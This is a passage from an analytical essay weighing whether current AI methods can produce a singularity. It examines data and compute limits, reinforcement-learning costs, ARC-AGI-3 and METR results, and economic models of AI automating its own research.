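If data explains most of the gains, the puzzle about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 is easier to solve, because developers can train similar networks on very different data. That would also weaken the idea that progress depends on rare inventions, since developers filter web pages mostly by trying things and keeping what works. However, Patel and Han used only tiny models. They suspect that filtering helps large models less, because a large network has enough capacity to learn from both good and mediocre text.

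### Kaplan's statement

Most of these studies barely cover the period since 2024, when developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning. Some evidence about it comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

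Pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their computation have typically been too high.

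Leading models used about 10^25 operations in early 2024, according to the 2024 study. If that number had kept growing fourfold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^26 by mid-2026, more than three times Kaplan's figure. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, also "confidently" ruled out growth in training computation as the reason for the company's recent acceleration.

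Kaplan also compared pretraining loss with scores on an index of ability that Anthropic uses. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve its models mainly by making the pretrained model larger. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. In this case, a new training method raised the score more than a large increase in scale did.

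This doesn't show that computation has stopped mattering. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computation, and companies publish too little for outsiders to tell how much of the gain came from the idea rather than from spending more on it. Figures for the computation used to train a released model also leave out the experiments that led to it. Kaplan himself calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. OpenAI attributes its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in both research and computation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

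If Kaplan is right that public estimates for recent models are inflated, studies that relied on them have underestimated the contribution of new ideas. But his "algorithmic progress" can include better data and better reinforcement learning as well as changes to the network, so it could account for most progress even if nobody has invented anything as important as the transformer.

### From past gains to the next step

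Sceptics can find support in this history. Gundlach and colleagues suggest future progress may depend on discovering fundamentally new architectures, because small refinements contributed little in their experiments. Reasoning models are a more recent example of a single idea that mattered a great deal. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

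But AI can improve greatly without a paradigm shift, in which developers replace the basic design, as it did with the transformer and reasoning models. If the next important idea is of the same kind, both the people who say AI needs new ideas and those who say the existing design is enough will be right.

Calling one method a hundred times as efficient as another also means assuming that the older one could reach the same performance with a hundred times the computation. That is reasonable for LSTMs and transformers predicting text. But the strongest sceptics think today's models lack abilities that no amount of computation would give them. If they are right, the invention that supplies such an ability won't have a finite efficiency gain, and nobody could have learned from past efficiency gains that it was needed.

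The record is therefore better evidence about how quickly AI can improve at things it can already partly do. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, an LSTM given a few thousand times as much computation might match a 2023 transformer. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much more computation a language model would need to judge which research problems are worth several years of work.

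## Whether current methods are approaching a limit

Past efficiency gains can't show whether existing methods will reach a limit before they produce a competent AI researcher, so it makes sense to look for limits directly. Developers might run out of text, chips or money, or reinforcement learning might become too expensive. Models might also lack an ability that more training wouldn't give them.

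In each case, developers may not have reached the limit yet, or they may have got past it by improving the existing design. A limit is evidence that a singularity needs a new kind of AI only if it remains after serious attempts to improve the existing design.

### Running out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, after adjusting for quality and repetition. If trends continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if developers trained them on more text than usual for their size.

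A rough calculation suggests that some leading developers are still well short of needing all the available text. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. The Chinchilla researchers recommended roughly 20 tokens per weight, so the full 300 trillion tokens would suit a network with 15 trillion weights, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations to train. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26, at least 270 times less. If training runs grew fourfold a year from 10^26 operations, they would need all the text in about four years. Developers often use more than 20 tokens per weight because small networks are cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per weight, the text would last a little under three years.

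Developers can reuse training text, but only up to a point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained small models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. The models' predictions improved at first, then got worse as the models overfitted, learning the particular texts instead of general patterns. Making the network ten times larger helped only a little. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that the best recipe for repeated text can require too many sequential training steps to be practical for a developer with a deadline.

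In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5 billion tokens from the web, then had it rewrite the same documents as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists, and explanations of mathematics. A new model of the same size, trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites, beat the best model trained on the originals alone, even though the researchers had added no outside information. This held at every size they tried, up to 3 billion weights.

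The rewriting takes extra computation. Under Roberts and colleagues' formula, total computation rises by a third if the rewriter is as large as the new model and half the training tokens are rewrites. Another method, in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), took five times as much computation as plain repetition for a model with 400 million weights, but only 2.6 times as much for one with 1.1 billion.

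A model can also do better on some kinds of text than the model that wrote part of its training data. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a model on data that was 32 per cent rewrites, using a tenth of the computation used to train the rewriter. The new model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did, but it was slightly worse on average, mainly because it was weaker at code.

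Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* gives a less hopeful account, based on the annual AI Index. It reports that synthetic text can't fully replace human text in pretraining, and that mixing the two speeds up training but doesn't produce better models than high-quality human text does. The rewriting experiments are evidence against this last claim, but only for small models. They used 5 billion tokens, one sixty-thousandth of Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, and a company that already has trillions of tokens may gain less from rewrites.

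Leading developers have also replaced some human text with reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or games where a model can practice a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and cites guesses that they use around a fifth of their computation to generate more data. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

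Expert know-how is scarcer. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds these environments, told Transformer that he needs specialists in attacking AI systems to design some of the tasks, and that the supply of good ones is limited. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks the same shortage would stretch an intelligence explosion over several years. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings and would fail in their first attempt to use them. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought replies that an AI with a good enough learning algorithm would need only a little human data in each field.

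Developers have found ways around the shortage of public text without changing the basic design, at least for now, but they still lack enough expert know-how. Davidson's answer to that second shortage assumes a more efficient learning algorithm than they have today.

### Chips and money

Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown isn't statistically significant and may just reflect buyers being between generations of Nvidia chips. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

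The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the chip industry has increased its output, by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. But a share can't exceed 100 per cent. If two companies together start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total only triples, they will have about 80 per cent of it within five years.

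After that, fourfold growth would require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. Epoch AI suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year from there gives $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, which is more than half of what the world now produces in a year. AI would have to speed up the economy enormously to pay for that. Funding is already getting tighter. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

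Developers have therefore not yet reached a limit on computing power, but they will probably reach one around 2030. It would slow progress but not stop it, because companies that spent the same amount every year would still add chips. But if AI still can't do research as well as people by the early 2030s, the view that existing methods are enough will depend much more on new ideas.

### The price of reinforcement learning

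Toby Ord thinks a limit on reinforcement learning is closer. His late 2025 paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared the effects of using more computation to train OpenAI's reasoning models by reinforcement learning and using more to let them think longer about each answer. On a mathematics contest, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

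Companies could afford such increases because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the computation used for pretraining, or about 9 per cent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, so the developer needs 5.5 times as much total computation for the same improvement. A chart from xAI suggested that, by July 2025, its Grok 4 model had used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

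Ord estimated that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which no company could pay for. He thought there might be one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected most gains to come from having models reason for longer, which costs more.

Companies keep most of the relevant training curves secret, so outsiders can't check whether his exchange rate still holds. He allowed for another jump or two, so the rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with his view. But some of that progress seems to have come from elsewhere, since OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in February.

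His prediction about thinking time also fits poorly with at least one recent result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on unfamiliar games at different levels of reasoning effort. With OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 96.7 per cent at the lowest setting and 98.6 per cent at the highest. The highest setting also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $23,000. These games may be unusual, but on them a better model did not need longer, more expensive thinking.

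Longer thinking is also becoming easier to provide. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow about a hundredfold in three years. Ord has probably identified a real limit on one source of progress, but AI would stall only if developers had no other way to improve it.

### Unfamiliar games

Those games belong to the latest version of Chollet's ARC puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, a player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal without instructions, and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. The leading AI models scored below 1 per cent in March, but by September one of them had almost a perfect score. These are some of ARC Prize's *Results*:

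| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
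| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores depend partly on the setup. When GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7 per cent. It reached 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's system also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to win. Astra wrote down each game's rules and the positions of objects in a compact notation of its own, then used these notes to plan. LeCun's critics can fairly point out that a language model built and used a world model here, at least for simple worlds.

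The result is also evidence about sample efficiency, because each action is a piece of experience. Astra learned a new game from less experience than most people needed. But it started with far more prior knowledge than any person has, which lowers its score under Chollet's formula for intelligence. Training is still as wasteful as Sutskever says. For research, however, a trained model's ability to learn from a few new experiments may matter more. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that the best models can do this when the rules are simple and fixed.

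Smaller teams have made progress too. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56 per cent. The winning score on the contest's private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03 per cent last year to 91.25 per cent, and anyone can run the winning programs offline.

In March, AI systems seemed unable to learn an unfamiliar game quickly. Within six months, developers had added this ability while still using pretrained language models, which counts as removing a limit by improving the existing design.

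### Memory that lasts

There is less evidence of progress on continual learning. An agent submitted to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* in May carried learned weights from one game to the next and scored 63.1 per cent on the public games. That month, an agent with tools for memory and running code, but no such learning, scored 5.2 per cent. The comparison is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the two agents probably differed in other ways and anyone could practise on the public games.

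GPT-6 Astra then did better without the new kind of learning, using only its preserved reasoning and condensed history.

These tasks are very short, though. People in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so the scores are little evidence about skills that take years to build. Attempts to remove this limit have been less successful than attempts to remove the other proposed limits, though regular retraining may be enough for an AI researcher.

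### Jobs that take days

Tests of paid work come closer to measuring the abilities a singularity requires. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that professionals had already completed for money, and counted how often judges found the agent's work at least as good. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had come out two months earlier.

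A fixed limit should make scores level off, but scores on these projects have risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects, so AI can't yet replace a freelancer.

METR measures the length of task that AI can complete by timing people on a range of software and research tasks, then estimating the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes. METR reports in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because there were too few long tasks to set a firm upper bound. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours, but only a quarter of the time on tasks that take 2 to 4 hours.

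METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that even its updated task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. METR therefore ran short of hard tasks before it found the models' limit.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year. If that continued, AI would have an even chance of completing a two-year research project, about 4,000 hours of work, by late 2028. At METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months, it would take until 2031. Neither date is reliable. The post raises the possibility that noise has exaggerated the recent trend, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone covers an elevenfold range, more than a year's growth at the faster rate. Unlike a two-day task, a two-year project also requires the researcher to decide repeatedly whether to carry on.

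### Earlier walls

People have announced a limit on deep learning several times before. In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than its predecessors. Marcus's advice to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation has held up better than his warning about scaling.

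In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", could learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Within about a year, models were answering questions about this correctly.

The forum post *The Data Wall is Important*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, warned against trusting a straight line on a graph when one of the inputs behind it was running out. At a conference in December 2024, Sutskever predicted that pretraining as developers knew it would end, because there is only one internet. He seemed right for more than a year, until OpenAI's pretraining sped up.

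Overall progress in AI capabilities sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Chollet was also right that larger pretrained models would not solve his original puzzles by themselves, since high scores came only after developers trained models to reason. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model still scored 37.6 per cent in December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025).

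Forecasts of a limit were right when they concerned a single input, such as larger networks or more web text. They were wrong when they assumed that AI would stall once that input ran short, or that it could not acquire a certain piece of knowledge. This record is a weak reason to doubt the next claim that AI has reached a limit. Developers have found a major substitute for pretraining only once in this period, when they turned to reasoning, and one success does not show that there will always be another.

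### What a real stop would look like

A slowdown in AI progress might only mean that companies had run out of chips or money. The evidence that existing methods had reached a limit would be much stronger if abilities stopped improving while computation kept growing.

Suppose that scores on the Remote Labor Index, with new projects every year, stay at about 70 per cent from 2028 to 2031 while the largest training runs grow 64-fold. Suppose also that the remaining failures are all of one kind, in which models that do week-long jobs well do badly when they have to learn a client's business over several months, and that several companies have tried better notes, longer inputs and frequent retraining without success. Most people who think existing methods are enough should then change their minds. If a system that learned mainly from its own experience went on to do those jobs with no more computation,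 that would settle most of the remaining disagreement.

A perfect benchmark score is weaker evidence in the other direction. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but its 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 showed that it could not handle every new problem. A system that does well on ARC-AGI-3 may likewise do badly on the next version. ARC Prize had warned from the start that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI, since every game has fixed rules and a definite end. But according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, and it would be unfair to dismiss that rise now that it has happened.

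Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions sometimes leak into the training data. They suggest watching for events that are harder to fake, such as AI independently completing several-week software projects or automating more than half of AI research. Either would be better evidence than any score on a set of games, because the AI would be doing the work itself rather than a short, easily scored substitute.

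## Whether AI improving AI would run away

If AI took over most AI research, progress would speed up. It might speed up once and then settle at the new pace, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner until AI was far beyond human ability. Most attempts to predict which would happen use the same equation from economics, and much of the dispute is about one number in it.

### The standard equation

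In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research adds to technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how people have since applied it to AI. The original form is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ measures crowding, as it did for teams of AI agents. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances.

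For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software, and assume that AI can already do research as well as a person. The number of AI researchers a company can run is then C × A, where C is its computing power. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

Here k contains everything that stays fixed, including the company's chips. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. The doubling also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The percentage growth rate therefore keeps rising if λ is larger than β (r above 1) and falls if λ is smaller (r below 1).

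Take λ to be 0.6. If β is 0.4, r is 1.2, and if β is 0.8, r is 0.8. With k at 1 per year and A starting at 1, the solutions are

A = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5) when r = 1.2

A = (1 + 0.2t)^5 when r = 0.8

| Years | A when r = 1.2 | A when r = 1 | A when r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | Infinite | 148 | 32 |

When r is 0.8, A takes ten years to reach 243 and never becomes infinite. After one year, though, the outer columns differ by only 23 per cent, so it would be hard to tell early on which one described a real company.

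Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The infinity is a sign that the equation must stop applying before year 5. He adds that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of equally good researchers rather than an increase in intelligence. He considers the equation something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

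### A ceiling on the present design

In this equation, ideas get harder to find but never run out. A real design, though, might have a best possible version. Ord suggests, for example, that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of the most intelligent system that could run on the same amount of computation.

A simple way to include such a limit is to add a ceiling, K, for the present paradigm:

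dA/dt = A^1.2 (1 − A/K)

Nobody knows the real value of K, so 1,000 serves here as an illustration. Growth looks explosive at first, and A reaches half the ceiling after 3.8 years. It reaches 99 per cent after five years, when it would have become infinite without the ceiling, and then stalls.

If somebody now finds a design with a ceiling of a million, the explosion resumes and gets halfway to the new ceiling in less than a year. But if the search takes nine years, which was Alexander's median wait for an advance as big as the transformer, it lasts longer than both bursts of growth together. If the AI researchers can find the new design in a month, the ceiling barely delays growth.

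An r above 1 therefore doesn't show that existing methods can produce a superintelligence, because the ceiling must also be high enough. Transformer expects AI to need new paradigms before it can learn much more from each piece of data, which would mean existing methods have a low ceiling on at least that ability. An r below 1 doesn't settle the question either, because a new paradigm might make new ideas easier to find and so lower β.

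### How long a generation takes

Many people assume that anything growing faster than an exponential must be heading for a mathematical singularity, where it would become infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this is true of kA^r but not in general. One exception is

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it never becomes infinite. Ord thinks this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total grows, because they learn from one another. He later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula, on the grounds that a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge.

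A new AI system can't help with research until somebody has designed, trained and tested it, but the standard equation ignores this delay and treats improvement as continuous. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time. His more important result is that a true singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero, fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a limited amount. A then can't become infinite in a finite time, even if every generation is a million times better than the last.

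In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Computers become infinitely fast at the end of year 4. But if nobody can design and manufacture a new chip in less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast at the end of year 4 as at the start. After that they double every three months, a 16-fold increase each year, which would still be astonishing but is ordinary exponential growth.

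Some loops in AI research are very short. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore thinks an explosion might have several phases. Growth would begin at its present rate, accelerate as AI took over the research and shortened the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

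There could still be a singularity in the everyday sense, with people's lives changing beyond prediction, even if no quantity becomes infinite. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Estimating r

People still direct AI research, so nobody can yet measure r in a fully automated loop. Tom Davidson and his colleagues estimate it from past progress. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ / A^β. If that rate has stayed steady while A and L both grew, L^λ and A^β must have grown by the same factor. The ratio of λ to β is then the increase in the logarithm of efficiency (A) divided by the increase in the logarithm of research effort (L).

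Davidson and his colleagues compared progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They found that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

This estimate depends heavily on what counts as effort. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, the ratio of λ to β is log 3 / log 2, or 1.58. With λ at 0.6, β is 0.38 and r is 1.22, which implies an explosion. But the leading companies' computing power has roughly quadrupled each year. If that is the better measure of effort, the ratio is log 3 / log 4, or 0.79, which makes β 0.76 and r 0.84 and implies a gradual slowdown.

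David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and objects only to the growth they expect afterwards. He says they must show that this growth will be very fast and will continue over many orders of magnitude. He cites a 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and the United Nations now expects the total to level off at around 11 billion.

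Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so the industry needed far more labour and money to maintain that rate.

The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. Chips that double in capacity every two years improve about three-million-fold in 43 years. An 18-fold increase in effort sustained that pace, so each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 14 per cent. In an automated loop, each doubling of efficiency would double the number of AI researchers. On these figures λ is about five times β, and r is about 1.5 if λ is 0.6.

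AI software may not behave like chips, and chipmakers also needed enormous amounts of capital. But everyone who uses the standard equation already assumes that ideas get harder to find. An explosion fails to start only if they get harder to find faster than the workforce can compensate. The same condition applies to a more recent economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. That makes an explosion less likely, but how much less depends on the size of the effect.

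Thorstad's point about sustained growth is harder to answer. We can't tell from the 43-year record for chips how much room for improvement was left in 2014, and he notes that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has. That would be a limit on growth, which we can't detect by estimating r.

### Chips for experiments

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says that his main disagreement with people like Christiano is over a "software-only singularity", an explosion in which AI uses a fixed stock of chips, and a roughly fixed amount of real data, more and more efficiently. The standard equation includes chips for running the AI researchers but not for testing their ideas, which takes a lot of computation.

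Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent reading, thinking and programming, and 40 spent waiting for experiments. If AI does the first part instantly, the project still takes 40 days, so research is only 2.5 times as fast. Adding more AI researchers would not shorten the wait.

Better researchers might speed up research further, because they need fewer experiments. In the TasteVal study, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human experts. At that rate the 40 days would shrink to about 17, and research would be nearly six times as fast as before. More efficient algorithms would also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. But developers often use the computation this saves to run larger experiments, and they may have to. The transformer's advantage over older networks grew with size, so researchers who could run only small tests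 would underestimate some of the best ideas.

In September, OpenAI named computing power and hard-to-automate tasks as possible constraints on its progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Each constraint would matter more as AI removed the others. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but staff had been using both more AI and more chips, so it is unclear which was responsible.

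OpenAI has also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. According to its *Research acceleration*, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, but taken literally, the first answer means that a team with agents and 70 per cent of its chips does as well as a team with all its chips and no agents. The agents would then be worth about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in computing power. That is a lot for a tool that hardly existed two years ago, but far less than an explosion would need.

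In July two researchers at METR (2026) summarised a paper they wrote with seven economists on the economics of AI improving AI. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments, and chips for training and running models. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

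If Naam is right that the loop is five to ten times too weak, the gains would shrink quickly. If people made AI 10 per cent better, the better AI would add only another 1 to 2 per cent. For the process to keep going without people, each gain would have to produce another at least as large.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from inside OpenAI. From January to July, its models completed without help only 86 per cent of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that the models could do tasks of about 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. Scores on general tests had suggested about four hours, 16 times as long, for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from that summer. He admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain it. He also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI helped with or led more than 90 per cent of research and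 development tasks but did none of them alone.

His other evidence is that OpenAI's AI use grew 124-fold while its number of experiments grew only 1.6-fold. The number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, because it is limited by the supply of chips. Researchers may also have used the extra AI to design better experiments, or for work unrelated to them. If AI use did measure effort and the number of experiments did measure progress, λ would be about 0.1, and r would be below 1 unless ideas hardly got harder to find.

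Naam doesn't deny that AI will one day improve itself without human help, but he doubts that this will run away "without a major conceptual breakthrough". He is therefore closer to the sceptics on the question of whether a singularity needs something new. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In September Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but this part of his case soon became harder to defend. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in early November found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's progress would have sped up by only about 20 per cent without AI's help.

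Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR relied on Anthropic's own index of ability and the company removed a lot of data from the public version. Some critics argued that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but the objection still matters if Anthropic used the extra chips for experiments.

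The acceleration looks smaller at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* also measured results. According to a Russian account of it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on a version of Epoch AI's index since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024.

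### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's November figures are also more recent than the ones Naam used. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The results varied a great deal with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
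| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time also could not yet be relied on to run a project. If a week's work consisted of ten such tasks, and a single failure ruined the whole week, the agent would finish about one week in 2,400 without help. The odds are better in real projects, because an agent that notices a failure can try again.

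The agents' ideas are improving more slowly than their programming. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers were developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

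By October, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI has reported no comparable rise in progress. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, more research activity doesn't by itself show that science is moving faster.

Success rates are also the wrong kind of evidence for estimating r, because they show how much of the research AI has taken over, whereas r determines how the pace of progress changes afterwards. A company could automate all of its research and still have an r of 0.8. Progress would jump when the last task was automated, and then its growth rate would slowly fall.

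### How large a speed-up people expect

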